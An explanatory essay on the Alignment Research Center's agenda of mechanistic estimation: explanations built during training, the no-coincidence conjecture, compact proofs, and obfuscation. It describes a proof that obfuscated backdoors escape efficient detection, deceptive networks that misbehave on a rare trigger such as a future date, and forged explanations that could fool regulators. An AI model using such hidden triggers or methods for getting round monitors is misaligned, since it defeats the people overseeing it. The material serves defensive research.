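In his 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Christiano describes a family of estimators G_m(X|π), where X is the quantity to estimate, m is the computing budget, and π is information given to the estimator. If X comes from a random network, π can be empty. For a structured network with a trillion parameters, he hopes for a single π, also with about a trillion parameters, that makes G_m accurate on typical questions about the network. π leaves out details with no structure behind them, such as the exact split among the 1,024 cases, which G_m computes as m grows.

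Christiano's 2022 search began with a particular behavior, such as predicting smiling faces. Under the new plan, the search builds up an explanation of the network itself, and people can choose their questions afterwards.

Christiano adds that a very specific question, one that takes n bits to state, may need another n bits of advice. For a short question, this extra advice is negligible next to a trillion parameters. But "how often does the catastrophe detector raise the alarm?" is a long question if the detector is a large neural network, because stating it requires writing down all the detector's parameters. ARC's formulation deals with this by counting the detector as part of M_θ, so π has to explain the detector too.

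### Finding the explanation during training

The principle so far implies only that π exists. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but he gives less than even odds that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. He has some optimism because mathematicians have found thousands of phenomena by hand and reliably explained them by hand. Gradient descent now finds far more complex phenomena, and he hopes it can find their explanations too.

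The train-and-explain version expresses this hope as a formal conjecture. A training algorithm T takes a random seed s and produces the parameters θ = T(s). The seed supplies every random choice in training, including the initial weights and the data for each step. An explaining algorithm E takes the same seed and produces the explanation π = E(s). The conjecture reads:

The train-and-explain conjecture is that every architecture M has an estimator G with the following property. For every training algorithm T, there is an explaining algorithm E, with Time(E) ≤ O(Time(T)), such that G meets three conditions for every tolerance ε > 0: it is mechanistic, it runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²), and its error is no larger than that of sampling, on average over both s and c.

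Because E has the same seed as T, it can follow the whole training run and add to π as structure forms in θ, rather than decipher the finished weights, which could be much harder. The version without training is the special case where T and E have unlimited time, so T can choose the worst possible θ and E the most helpful possible π. ARC conjectures that for any limits on T's time or memory, some adequate E can work within the same limits. If E takes exactly as long as T, the alignment tax is 100%, which ARC considers small relative to the benefit of avoiding catastrophe.

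In the conjecture, E is chosen after T, so each training algorithm may need its own explaining algorithm. The conjecture gives no method for designing one, so even if it is true, ARC would still have to design an E for the training methods that developers use.

The accuracy requirement also averages over seeds, and so over possible training runs, while a developer usually cares about one particular run. Suppose the outputs lie between 0 and 1, and G is completely wrong about one training run in a million. This adds at most 0.000001 to the average squared error. With a variance of 0.25 and a budget of 10,000 samples, the conjecture allows an average squared error of 0.000025, so G could fail on that run and still meet the requirement.

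### Why G does not check the explanation

The conjecture doesn't require G to verify that π is true. ARC thinks this is acceptable because a proof of the conjecture for some architecture would already guarantee that the explanations from E lead to accurate estimates on average.

ARC also gives an example where verification would be impractical. Suppose T tries many random settings of θ and keeps one whose average output is unusually high. Nothing in the network's structure explains the high average, which results only from selecting among many candidates. E can record that the average is high because it followed the selection, but it has no short way to prove this to G, so G has to accept it without verification.

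Letting G verify π would require giving it about |θ| times as long to run, to make up for the selection that might have gone into θ. For a network with a trillion parameters, that is at least a trillion times as long. ARC does not expect this to be feasible and prefers the version without verification. In that version, a mistake in the design of E can affect the estimate because no later step checks for it.

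### A wide network with a trained second layer

ARC has described one serious attempt to carry out this plan on a trained network. The network has n₀ inputs, a very wide hidden layer of n₁ neurons, and a single output. The first-layer weights W keep their random initial values, and gradient descent trains only the second-layer weights v. In the notation of the principle, v is θ and W is the context c. The inputs are drawn from a normal distribution instead of being random bits.

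ARC uses cumulant propagation for networks with random weights. Cumulants are statistics that include the mean, the variance and the correlations among two or more quantities. The method tracks low-order cumulants, which involve few quantities at a time, and drops most of the others because they are usually small. With the worst choice of v, some high-order cumulants may be larger than the low-order ones, and dropping them could make the estimate very inaccurate.

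ARC therefore approximates f(x), the signal that reaches the output neuron before the neuron applies its activation function (the fixed nonlinear rule that turns a neuron's input into its output). The cumulants of f(x) would be enough to find the network's average output. The approximation is a polynomial in the n₀ inputs, which ARC writes as a combination of Hermite polynomials, a standard family that suits normally distributed inputs. The coefficients of degree d form a d-dimensional array, or tensor, with n₀ᵈ entries, and π stores these tensors.

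With 100 inputs and a million hidden neurons, for example, the tensors of degrees one, two and three have 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 entries. Together they are about as long as v, so they fit within the limit on π. ARC found that π can hold all the tensors G needs if the number of samples G has to match is smaller than the number of hidden neurons.

ARC believes that an algorithm can learn these tensors in parallel with gradient descent. The setting makes this easier because the signal f(x) is a sum of the hidden neurons' outputs weighted by v, so each coefficient in the tensors is a sum with the same weights. Small changes to v during training therefore change the coefficients in proportion, without the sudden jumps that could make Christiano's stepwise argument fail. If gradient descent also trained W, the coefficients would depend on the weights in a more complicated way.

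As of November 2025, ARC had not worked out how G should use the tensors. Each cumulant of f(x) is an infinite sum whose terms combine several copies of the tensors. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, brute force is fast enough for G to approximate the sum. If the layer is large but not enormous, G needs a faster method. ARC was looking for efficient ways to calculate the terms and for ways to skip the negligible ones. A term can matter only if every tensor in it is large in a certain technical sense, so G could abandon a term once it reached a small tensor.

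In 2022 Christiano expected the search for explanations to be the main technical risk, but in this example ARC knew what the explanation should contain and had a plausible way to find it. ARC could not yet finish the estimator. Even a finished estimator might be slower than sampling in practice, because it would probably be very complicated. ARC also saw reasons to expect it to be faster, since an algorithm that matches sampling for the worst possible v may beat it for a typical one. ARC calls the setting fairly narrow. Extending it would mean adding layers, training all of them, and allowing hidden layers about the same size as the input.

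### The missing inductive step

By May 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had an estimation algorithm that outperforms sampling on wide multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a simple kind of layered network, with random weights. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton compares ARC's larger goal to a proof by induction, which shows that a statement holds in a base case and that whenever it holds at one step, it also holds at the next. Every network begins training with random weights, so ARC regards its result as part of the base case. The inductive step would be an algorithm that updates the explanation after each step of gradient descent so that the estimator remains accurate. Hilton expects this to be much harder.

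Hilton describes roughly what the update would involve. The algorithm for random networks treats the activations in each layer as normally distributed, then tracks the lowest-order deviations from that assumption. In a trained network, particular higher-order deviations can become much more important. He suspects that π could specify which ones to track, and that each gradient step would require only an incremental change to this advice.

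This is Christiano's stepwise argument in a form that researchers could test on a small network. They could stop training at any step, run G with the current π, and compare its estimate with the average from a very large sample. If G suddenly became less accurate than sampling, they would know which gradient step to study.

The comparison with induction also has a weakness. Each step of an inductive proof preserves the statement exactly, but an algorithm that updates π may introduce a small error at each step. If these errors accumulated over a long training run, π could be almost perfect after the first hundred steps and worthless by the end. The update must therefore correct earlier errors, or at least keep them from growing.

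One idea is for π to compress the trained weights by describing a new random distribution, more structured than the initial one, from which the weights look like a typical draw. G could then treat the trained network as a random one drawn from this new distribution. Hilton doubts that this works as stated, because a network might begin by applying a one-way function, such as a cryptographic hash, to its own weights. The structure that matters might then lie in the function's output, and compressing the weights could miss it.

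In June 2026 Winer wrote that good toy examples of identifying structure and using it in an estimator would be a huge win, and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag". As of 28 September 2026, his overview was still the newest post on ARC's blog, so ARC had not announced an inductive step there.

### From watching training to changing the network

Winer's overview for ARC also describes how this approach would help align a powerful AI system. Developers would monitor training to detect structure as the network acquires it, and convert that structure into advice for a mechanistic estimator. They would then give the estimator a description of the inputs the system is likely to receive, and use it to estimate something relevant to safety, such as the probability of catastrophic failure. Finally, they would train the network to make this estimate acceptably small.

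In *Competing with sampling*, ARC sets up this last stage as a contest between two optimization processes. One adjusts a distribution of inputs, D, to make catastrophe more likely, while the other adjusts the network to make it less likely. ARC wants D to be able to include inputs that nobody can produce. For instance, a network might act catastrophically only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge. ARC would like to train this behavior away without factoring the number.

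Training against an estimate is riskier than just reading it, because gradient descent may lower the estimate by finding networks whose failures the estimator misses. Winer therefore says that the estimator must be "adversarially robust". The train-and-explain conjecture does not directly guarantee this. It states that, for a given training algorithm T, a suitable E exists. In Winer's pipeline, however, T depends on E, because training uses estimates that G derives from E's explanation. To cover the pipeline, the conjecture would have to treat training and explaining as a single process.

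The pipeline also needs parts that the conjecture leaves out. One is a way to handle real-world inputs when developers have only examples and no formula for the distribution behind them. Winer says ARC has spent very little time thinking concretely about this, although he now sees it as a series of well-defined technical questions. Another is a mathematical definition of the behavior to reward. This definition could be slow and impractical to compute, but it would have to score the system's outputs or their effects on the world. He considers this the most neglected part of ARC's agenda and expects it will be years before ARC can test methods for it.

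## How large an explanation must be

The matching sampling principle allows π to be as long as θ, or some fixed multiple of that length. ARC's position is only that an explanation about as long as the network is enough. A much shorter explanation might exist, just as the law of gravity is far shorter than a table of planetary positions. The explanation might also have to be much longer. A circuit with 100 input bits has 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, and if listing them were the only way to explain its average output, nobody could write the explanation down, let alone find it during training.

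### Counting the bits

ARC's reason, given in a footnote, is that it would be an "outrageous coincidence" if an object contained much more structure than its size, apart from repetition. Counting the possible networks shows why.

If θ is |θ| bits long, there are 2^|θ| possible networks with the same architecture. Suppose a behavior would arise by chance in one network out of 2^s, and so carries s bits of surprise. If s is smaller than |θ|, many of the possible networks have the behavior by luck, and training may have selected one of them. If s is much larger than |θ|, we shouldn't expect even one to have it by luck. A network that does have the behavior probably has some structure that makes it more likely than it first seemed.

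This structure consists of facts about θ. A fact true of half the possible networks accounts for one bit. After |θ| independent facts of this kind, only one network is left, and everything else about it follows from those facts. Choosing θ can therefore add at most about |θ| bits of surprise to a network.

Hilton's circuit that always outputs TRUE is small enough to check. A circuit of that shape involves 45 yes-or-no choices: 30 places for a possible NOT gate, 14 gates that can be AND or OR, and the final gate. Its 256 TRUE outputs carry 256 bits of surprise at first, far more than selecting a lucky circuit from 2⁴⁵ could produce. The explanation is that the bottom half is the negation of the top half. A circuit with this pattern has only 22 free choices, all in the top half, so the pattern occurs in 2²² of the 2⁴⁵ circuits, or one in 2²³. That matches the 23 bits in Hilton's total.

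Smaller coincidences need no explanation. In a comment on ARC's work, Hilton considers 1,024 possibilities, each of which takes 10 bits to specify and should happen 1% of the time. About 10 of them will happen, and ARC doesn't claim that each has a reason. It expects a reason only when such coincidences happen much more often than that.

The count limits how much structure there is, but not how long it takes to work out the consequences of that structure. For example, in Christiano's Game of Life counterexample, the pattern that an estimator needs to know about follows from the rule but takes more bits to write down than the rule does.

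### Gowers's principle

The counting argument shows that luck is a very bad explanation of some behaviors, but it doesn't prove that a better one exists. For that, ARC relies on an idea from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who asked why mathematicians believe some unproved statements, such as that all ten digits are equally common in the decimal expansion of pi. ARC's 2025 paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* reports his answer that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If 3 made up 11% of the digits of pi, someone should be able to explain why. Since nobody can see any such reason, mathematicians conclude that the digits are probably equally common.

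ARC also gives an example of a strange pattern that turned out to be real. Odd primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians have a heuristic understanding of why, even though the only proof ARC knew of in 2025 assumed strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

Gowers's principle is only that a reason exists. ARC also needs the reason to be expressible in a formal language that an algorithm can read, and to be about as short as the thing it explains. Gowers's observation about mathematicians doesn't directly support either of these large additions.

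### A test case with reversible circuits

Neyman's post turns part of this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, in which every gate can run backwards, so no two inputs give the same output. The circuit C takes and returns 3n bits. The coincidence, P(C), is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

Suppose n is 20. About a trillion inputs (2⁴⁰) end in 20 zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random rearrangement of its inputs, each of these would have a chance of 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, of giving an output that also ends in 20 zeros. We should therefore expect about a million such cases. The probability of finding none is roughly

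(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ),

which for n = 20 amounts to about 1.5 million bits of surprise. ARC suggests random circuits with n² layers of n gates, where each gate is one of the 40,320 reversible functions on three bits. For n = 20, choosing all the gates and wires takes at most about 231,000 bits. Selection among these circuits could not plausibly produce a coincidence of 1.5 million bits. Yet some circuits do have the property. One of them simply flips every bit, so an input that ends in zeros gives an output that ends in ones.

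ARC conjectures that some fast program V can recognize a reason for the coincidence. V reads a circuit C and a piece of advice π, then accepts or rejects. Whenever P(C) is true, some π of reasonable length must make V accept. For 99% of random circuits, there must be no π that makes V accept.

The 99% makes V less strict than a proof checker. If it were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which means, roughly, that whenever a puzzle has no solution there is a short proof that it has none. Most complexity theorists doubt this. In ARC's example of what the weaker requirement allows, a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n with no visible structure. The expected number of cases that would violate P(C) is then about one, so P(C) is true with a probability of about 1/e, or 37%. V has to accept every such circuit for which P(C) is true, and it cannot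 distinguish these from the rest, so it accepts the others too.

ARC needed several attempts to find a statement that was neither trivial nor obviously wrong. In a setting about counting triangles in random graphs, the principle held for a relatively uninteresting reason. Another version concerned circuits that always output 1, but V could have handled those without advice by running the circuit on a few random inputs. ARC concedes that some clever use of sampling might make the reversible-circuit version trivial too.

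Even a proof of the conjecture would not establish ARC's size limit, because the conjecture allows the length of π to be any fixed power of the circuit's size. If the power were two, a network with a trillion parameters might need an explanation with 10²⁴ parameters. ARC believes a length only slightly more than proportional to the circuit's size is probably enough, but this is not part of the conjecture.

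Nobody appears to have published a proof or refutation of the conjecture. ARC suspects that if the conjecture is true, it cannot be settled from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. A later post, *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture*, proves that under an extra assumption, a slightly weaker form of the conjecture implies much stronger forms. One of the conjecture's proposers replied that a strong enough version of that assumption might make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, but doubted there was an easy way to show this.

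When ARC posted *A computational no-coincidence principle* on the Alignment Forum, it said that the conjecture dates from 2023 and that ARC had not worked on it directly for a while. It also called its belief in the conjecture partly "load-bearing" for the whole agenda, and said it might change direction if the conjecture were refuted.

### The Hadamard conjecture

ARC's researchers also tried the informal principle on famous theorems and conjectures. Matolcsi recalls that they could nearly always find a heuristic explanation that didn't seem much more complex than the statement, as with the twin primes. But he finds the principle dubious, and the case that worries him most is the Hadamard conjecture.

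A Hadamard matrix is a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. The Hadamard conjecture is that one exists for every size that is a multiple of four. A table with 100 rows has 4,950 pairs of rows, and two random rows agree in exactly 50 of their 100 positions about 8% of the time. Under the presumption of independence, which treats the pairs as independent, the expected number of Hadamard matrices among all 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible tables is about 2⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰, so we would expect none to exist. Mathematicians have nevertheless used algebraic methods to construct them at this size and many others. Each method explains why they exist at certain sizes, but as of 2025 none covered every multiple of four.

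Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect the conjecture to be true, yet Matolcsi and his colleagues found no simple argument for it. ARC is therefore more or less committed to believing that the conjecture is either false or has a simple explanation that everyone has missed. Matolcsi calls this an awkward belief to base an alignment agenda on.

Matolcsi raises two milder cases. One is the solution to the Basel problem, that the infinite sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ... equals pi squared divided by six. The other is Jacobi's four-square theorem, which gives the number of ways to write a whole number as a sum of four squares. Both have known proofs, but he isn't convinced that their simplest explanations are as simple as the statements. Without a formal language for explanations, there is no agreed way to measure this.

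These cases cast more doubt on the general principle than on the size limit for networks. The Hadamard conjecture takes perhaps a few hundred bits to state. If its shortest explanation took a million bits, that would count strongly against the principle, but a million bits is negligible next to a network with a trillion parameters. The size limit would fail only if explanations of very large objects were also thousands of times longer than the objects themselves, or if networks contained a great many facts like this one.

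### AlphaZero and the cost of a short explanation

Some networks have a complete description that is far shorter than their weights. Winer's example for ARC is AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. It learned from no outside data, so a short program containing the games' rules and the learning algorithm, plus a random seed, determines all its weights.

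An estimator G could hardly use this description, because G would have to repeat the whole training run just to get θ, which it had at the start. Training also takes vastly longer than the matching sampling principle allows G to run.

Winer suggests that the right advice might be a series of programs. The first is the short training program, and each one after it is longer but runs faster. The required length of π then depends on how quickly G has to use it.

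The usual measure of the shortest description is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. Winer notes that any strange property of a network lowers its Kolmogorov complexity. If only one network in 2ˢ has the property, we can list all the networks that have it and identify θ by its position in the list. This takes s fewer bits than writing out θ, apart from the bits needed to state the property. This reasoning is a rigorous counterpart of the counting argument, but compiling the list would take impossibly long.

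Kolmogorov complexity also counts bits that have nothing to do with structure. The results of a million coin flips have a complexity of about a million bits, even though the only important fact about them is that they are random. Sophistication is designed to leave out the randomness. It is roughly the length of the shortest program that specifies a set of strings in which the given string looks like a random member. For the coin flips, the set is all strings of a million bits, and the program is tiny. If each flip is written down twice in a row, the set is all strings with that repetition, so the program has to describe the repetition but not the results of the flips.

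This matches Hilton's idea that π could describe a distribution from which the trained weights look like a typical draw. But if the program can run with no time limit, AlphaZero's weights have very low sophistication, because the short training program is still allowed. A time limit rules that program out. Any replacement must produce the structure quickly, so it has to contain much of what the network learned during training. This is a good reason to expect a usable explanation of AlphaZero to be closer in size to its weights than to its training code.

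A time limit also makes both measures computable in principle, whereas no algorithm can compute the unlimited versions in general. The time-limited versions may still be hard to compute for a large network. Winer describes his thoughts on this part of the agenda as "half-baked".

### Explanations as compressed weights

In an appendix to *Competing with sampling*, ARC sketches how compression could lead to an estimator. An efficient compression of θ is a program significantly shorter than θ that rebuilds θ in time proportional to |θ| and then runs it. AlphaZero's training code is too slow to qualify.

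ARC's plan is to first find an estimator that needs no explanation and works on every network that has no efficient compression. ARC hopes that methods for random networks would do this, assuming that any structure that could mislead them would also make the weights compressible. For a network that does have an efficient compression, π would be the compressed version, reduced until it could not be compressed further. G would check that π rebuilds θ, then apply the first estimator to π.

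This plan would satisfy the size limit automatically, since a compression is shorter than what it compresses. It would also let G verify π with little computation, which the matching sampling principle doesn't require. But if training selected the weights from many random candidates, no efficient compression would reveal the selection, so π would have to include that fact separately.

An example illustrates Hilton's objection about one-way functions, from his post for the Alignment Research Center. Suppose a network applies a one-way function to its weights θ and uses the result, w, as its working weights, and someone tries about a billion settings of θ until w begins with 30 zeros. The zeros may affect how the network behaves, and they make w easy to shorten by 30 bits, but θ still looks random. To rebuild θ from the shortened w, a program would have to run the one-way function backwards,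 which is infeasible by design.

Hilton suggests that π should compress w instead of θ. That works in this example because we know where the structure is. In general, structure might appear at any stage of a network's computation, and π would have to record where it appears as well as what it is. Defining an explanation simply as a shorter version of the weights would then no longer be enough.

### Proofs about finding the largest number

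The best experimental evidence on how understanding a network affects the length of an explanation comes from proofs, which are easier to measure than heuristic explanations. In the ARC-funded paper *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers on the same task from different random seeds. Each network reads four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and has to output the largest. On average, the networks are right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

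The researchers worked out how one of the networks does this, then confirmed that the others work the same way. A network gives more attention to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of one, and copies whatever it attends to. The researchers used this explanation to derive 102 proof strategies, each of which computes a guaranteed lower bound on a network's accuracy. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute the bound. The table shows some of the strategies, with rounded operation counts and average bounds.

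| Proof strategy | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also treat groups of small numbers together | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also replace two parts of the network with simple approximations | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| The same, with a cruder limit on the error of the approximations | 2²² | 0.0003% |

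The second strategy relies on the fact that, in this architecture, a network that is right on certain simpler inputs must also be right on every input that mixes them. This makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the accuracy it can guarantee by less than five percentage points. The next strategy makes the proof another 16 times shorter but lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 25 points.

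Better understanding improved this trade-off. Some of the shorter proofs approximate the attention mechanism by a single pattern, in which only the size of each number matters. Proofs of the same length gave tighter bounds for networks that came closer to this pattern. Where the researchers could not shorten a proof, they often lacked an explanation too. For example, they found no way to bound the copying step with little computation, and suspect this is partly because they don't know in detail how the network copies.

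The last row of the table shows how badly a short proof can fail. Attention in these networks depends on a product of several matrices, and the researchers could approximate each matrix by a simple pattern with a small error. These errors mostly cancel in the actual product, but nobody knew a short reason why. A proof therefore had to allow for the worst possible combination of errors, which was orders of magnitude larger than the real error and made the bound useless. Gross and colleagues call this structureless error and suspect that in many cases no short, human-readable account of the cancellation exists.

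Suppose 10,000 errors, each of size 1, can be positive or negative. If the signs are independent, the total is typically about 100 in size. A proof that uses no information about the signs has to allow for a total as large as 10,000.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) later applied the method to a harder case, turning competing accounts of networks trained on an algebraic task into proofs. A more detailed account gave a tighter bound at the same proof length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a paper on the philosophy of interpretability, treats compact proofs as a general way to assess explanations. The tightness of the bound measures an explanation's accuracy, and the length of the proof measures its simplicity.

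These proofs all required people to write a strategy by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to generate one from a crosscoder, a tool that learns a dictionary of features that describe a network's activity at many layers at once. At each layer, the proof multiplies the error so far by the most that the layer could amplify it, then adds a new error. If each layer could double the error and added 0.01, the total after ten layers would be about 10, a thousand times the error added by a single layer.

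The team tried this on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories. It obtained meaningful bounds for individual layers of one type, but none for the whole model. Much of the new error at each layer arises because several features act on the same neuron. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts for about 30% of the total at a typical neuron. The team raised this to 80% by penalizing such overlaps, which increased the crosscoder's own error by 20%. Even then, a proof about the whole model remained impractical.

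### From proofs to heuristic explanations

The presumption of independence avoids the problem of structureless error by treating unexplained errors as unrelated, which is usually close to the truth when they have no structure. ARC tried this on the same largest-number task. Gabriel Wu wrote a heuristic explanation that roughly follows the proof with the 95.3% bound but estimates the error terms instead of bounding them. Its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than any of the bounds from the shortened proofs. Gross and colleagues also propose replacing worst-case bounds with heuristic guarantees.

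The link between understanding and length probably also holds for heuristic explanations. In surprise accounting, the surprise of the explanation corresponds to proof length, and the remaining surprise corresponds to looseness in the bound. But heuristic estimates lack the guarantee that a proof gives. A proven bound of 70% holds whatever else is true of the network, while a heuristic estimate of 99% could be badly wrong if it leaves out a piece of structure.

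The experiments provide less evidence about ARC's size limit, because they measure how long it takes to compute a bound, not how many bits of explanation the computation needs. The closest measure is a count of the numbers that a proof leaves unexplained, meaning those still needed to describe the network's behavior after accepting the structure that the proof assumes. This count falls from 2³⁰ for checking every input to between 2¹² and 2¹⁴ for the shorter proofs. The networks have 8,320 parameters, or about 2¹³. So in this toy case, a partial explanation leaves roughly as many numbers unexplained as the network has parameters, which fits ARC's middle position. However, people found the structure by hand, in networks with a single layer.

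### An account as large as the network

A trillion-parameter explanation of a trillion-parameter network may not seem to explain anything. For example, a second copy of θ would be within the size limit but give G no new information.

But two objects of the same size can differ greatly in what they let us calculate. Take a number N with hundreds of digits that is the product of two different large primes, p and q. Writing down p and q takes about as many digits as writing down N, and N already determines them. Someone who knows p and q can easily calculate how many of the whole numbers up to N share no factor with it other than 1, because there are (p − 1)(q − 1) of them. If N is large enough, there is no known practical way to calculate this from N alone.

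ARC likewise judges π by the predictions it makes possible. A copy of θ would not improve G's estimates, but an explanation that recorded which correlations matter would, even if it were as large as the network.

The objection is still right about human understanding. Nobody could check such an explanation by reading it, so people would have to rely on a proof about the method that produced it, or on its success at predicting results that they can also get by sampling. Those results don't include the rare failures that ARC most wants to predict.

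## What it would cost to find an explanation

A short explanation can still be very hard to find, like the prime factors of a large number. Cryptographers can similarly hide the structure of a whole program. This difficulty is a large part of ARC's case for building an explanation π during training instead of extracting it from the finished weights.

### Obfuscated programs

An indistinguishability obfuscator is an efficient algorithm that scrambles a circuit without changing its behavior. If two circuits of the same size give the same output on every input, no efficient algorithm can tell from the scrambled version which one was scrambled. "Efficient" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) credits Jain, Lin and Sahai with constructing such an obfuscator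 in 2021 from well-studied assumptions about which problems are hard. Winer writes in his overview for ARC that most cryptographers believe such obfuscators exist.

According to Winer, an efficient observer who looks at the finished code can learn nothing about the original algorithm except its input-output behavior. The formal definition is slightly weaker, because an observer may learn anything that every equivalent circuit of the same size would reveal. But if any one of those circuits reveals little about how it works, the scrambled version of a readable circuit reveals no more.

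Suppose someone writes a readable program θ₀ that misbehaves only in 2032, then obfuscates it to produce θ. θ₀ together with the obfuscator's random choices is a short explanation of θ. Anyone who has this explanation can check it by rerunning the obfuscator and comparing the result with θ. But someone who has only θ may have no feasible way to find the explanation.

This example doesn't contradict the matching sampling principle, which requires only that π exists. It does rule out any general method for computing π from θ. Winer accepts that analyzing a network's finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case if someone had obfuscated them in this way.

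### A backdoor that efficient inspection cannot detect

Christiano and colleagues proved a theorem that formalizes this concern as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker chooses a function f and a distribution of inputs. A random input from that distribution becomes the trigger, and the attacker builds a backdoored function f*, which disagrees with f on the trigger but agrees with it almost everywhere else. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, can read the function's complete description, and must decide which pair it received.

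With unlimited computing time, the defender almost always wins if the backdoor changes few enough outputs. For a neural network, that means a fraction much smaller than about one over the number of parameters, according to ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*. The defender trains several new models on samples of the function's behavior and raises the alarm if most of them disagree with the function on the given input.

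Christiano and colleagues prove that if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscators exist, then no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing for polynomial-size circuits. This is true even when f and f* differ on only one input.

In the proof, f uses a secret key K to compute a random-looking output bit for each input. To build f*, the attacker changes the key so that it still gives the right bit for every input except the trigger, then hardcodes the wrong bit for the trigger. Obfuscation hides the hardcoded bit, and the changed key reveals nothing about the right bit for the trigger.

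A rare trigger can be hard to notice even without cryptography. Thomas Read found a formula with n input bits that almost always checks whether the last two bits are both 1. It gives a different answer on only one input, in which every bit is 1 except the last. With 40 bits, that is one input in about a trillion. Yet on random inputs, each possible combination of signals reaches every gate at least an eighth of the time, so checking individual gates for unusual activity would reveal nothing. Rewriting the formula in a simpler form exposes a component that is active on only one input in 2³⁹.

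Some kinds of function, such as decision trees, are much easier to defend. A decision tree reads one input bit at a time until it reaches an answer. If a tree has few branches, most random inputs reach an answer after a few bits, but an input that triggers a rare backdoor must follow a long path in at least one of the two trees, the original or the backdoored one. The defender can therefore check the length of the input's path, which takes no longer than running the tree once.

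The theorem rules out an efficient defense that works for every circuit, but it doesn't show that ordinary trained networks are this hard to interpret. Christiano and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce their exact construction, though they find it much more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated in an informal sense. The trigger in the game is also random, whereas a deceptive network's own computation would determine when it misbehaves.

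### What an observer of training could learn

A defender who had the original key K would win easily by computing the right bit for the given input and comparing it with the function's output. The attacker used K to build f*, but the finished f* does not contain it. Similarly, anyone who watched θ₀ being obfuscated would have seen θ₀ first.

ARC hopes that training also exposes structure that is hard to recover later. In Winer's account, whenever the network learns a new fact, E adds it to π. The fact might be scientific, such as that a certain compound improves refrigerators but destroys the ozone layer, or it might be a rule of thumb for playing Go. If a network's harmful plan depended on science that no human knew, the estimated probability of catastrophe would still account for that science. Winer thinks that cryptography makes it infeasible to extract all these facts from the finished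 network, but that E could probably collect them during training.

Cryptography gives a strong reason to think that the finished weights are not enough to detect the trigger in the worst case, but little reason to think that a record of training is enough. Christiano and colleagues say only that the training process "may be enough information" to detect it. ARC suggests studying a version of the game in which the defender can see the attacker's whole computation. A proof that an efficient defender wins that version would provide part of the missing support.

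One difficulty is that the structure might be as hard to recognize in a record of gradient descent as in the final result. K is a single object with an obvious use, while the record consists of a huge number of small changes to the weights.

The training algorithm could also be obfuscated. If T runs a scrambled program that outputs θ, watching T may reveal no more than reading θ. The train-and-explain conjecture avoids this problem only because it lets E depend on T. An E with the unscrambled program built in would satisfy the conjecture, but perhaps nobody could write it. Real training code is readable, but a similar problem could arise when developers train one network to imitate another. If nobody watched the original network's training, its structure could reach the new network without ever being visible to E.

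### Explanations that nobody can check

The explanation of an obfuscated program is hard to find but easy to check. When training has picked a network from many candidates because its average happened to be unusual, the explanation is easy to find but hard to check. ARC therefore lets G accept π without checking it, instead of giving G about |θ| times as long to run.

An extreme case from ARC shows where the factor of |θ| comes from. In this hypothetical architecture, each θ gives a completely different random function, and an all-knowing selector picks the θ whose average output is furthest from 1/2. If θ is 1,000 bits long and each function takes 40 input bits and returns one bit, a typical function's average output differs from 1/2 by about 0.0000005. The most extreme of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ functions differs by about 37 times as much, or 0.000018.

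If π records that θ is the most extreme case, and in which direction, G can correct its estimate immediately. Otherwise G uses a default average of 1/2, and it has to run most of the trillion possible inputs to correct the error because the outputs have no structure. A sampler reaches an error of 0.000018 after about 800 million runs. G therefore needs about 1,400 times as many runs as the sampler, and this factor is the length of θ times a small constant.

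Verification would take less compute if there were less selection. If T had tried only a billion random settings, the same calculation would give a factor of roughly 40. But gradient descent finds settings that a billion random attempts would never find, so 40 is probably too low for real training.

An explanation that G cannot verify may be good enough for a developer who trusts its own records, but the lack of verification is a serious weakness for a regulator or a customer. A dishonest developer could falsely claim in π that training selected against some dangerous behavior, and G would return a reassuring estimate. The regulator or customer could compare G's estimates with sampling, but a forged π could be accurate about everything common enough to sample and wrong only about the rare failure.

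ARC's guarantee would apply to the explanations that a particular E produces alongside a particular T, on average over random seeds. An outsider would therefore need evidence that the developer ran those two algorithms and didn't alter the result. Repeating the run would provide that evidence, but it would take as much compute as the original and require the developer's code, data and seed. By contrast, anyone with the weights can check the compact proofs of Gross and colleagues, but those proofs exist only for very small networks.

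ARC's plan to use compressed weights as the explanation would restore a partial check, but Neyman writes that it is "unclear" to him whether an explaining process would have enough time to find the compression.

### Telling two mechanisms apart

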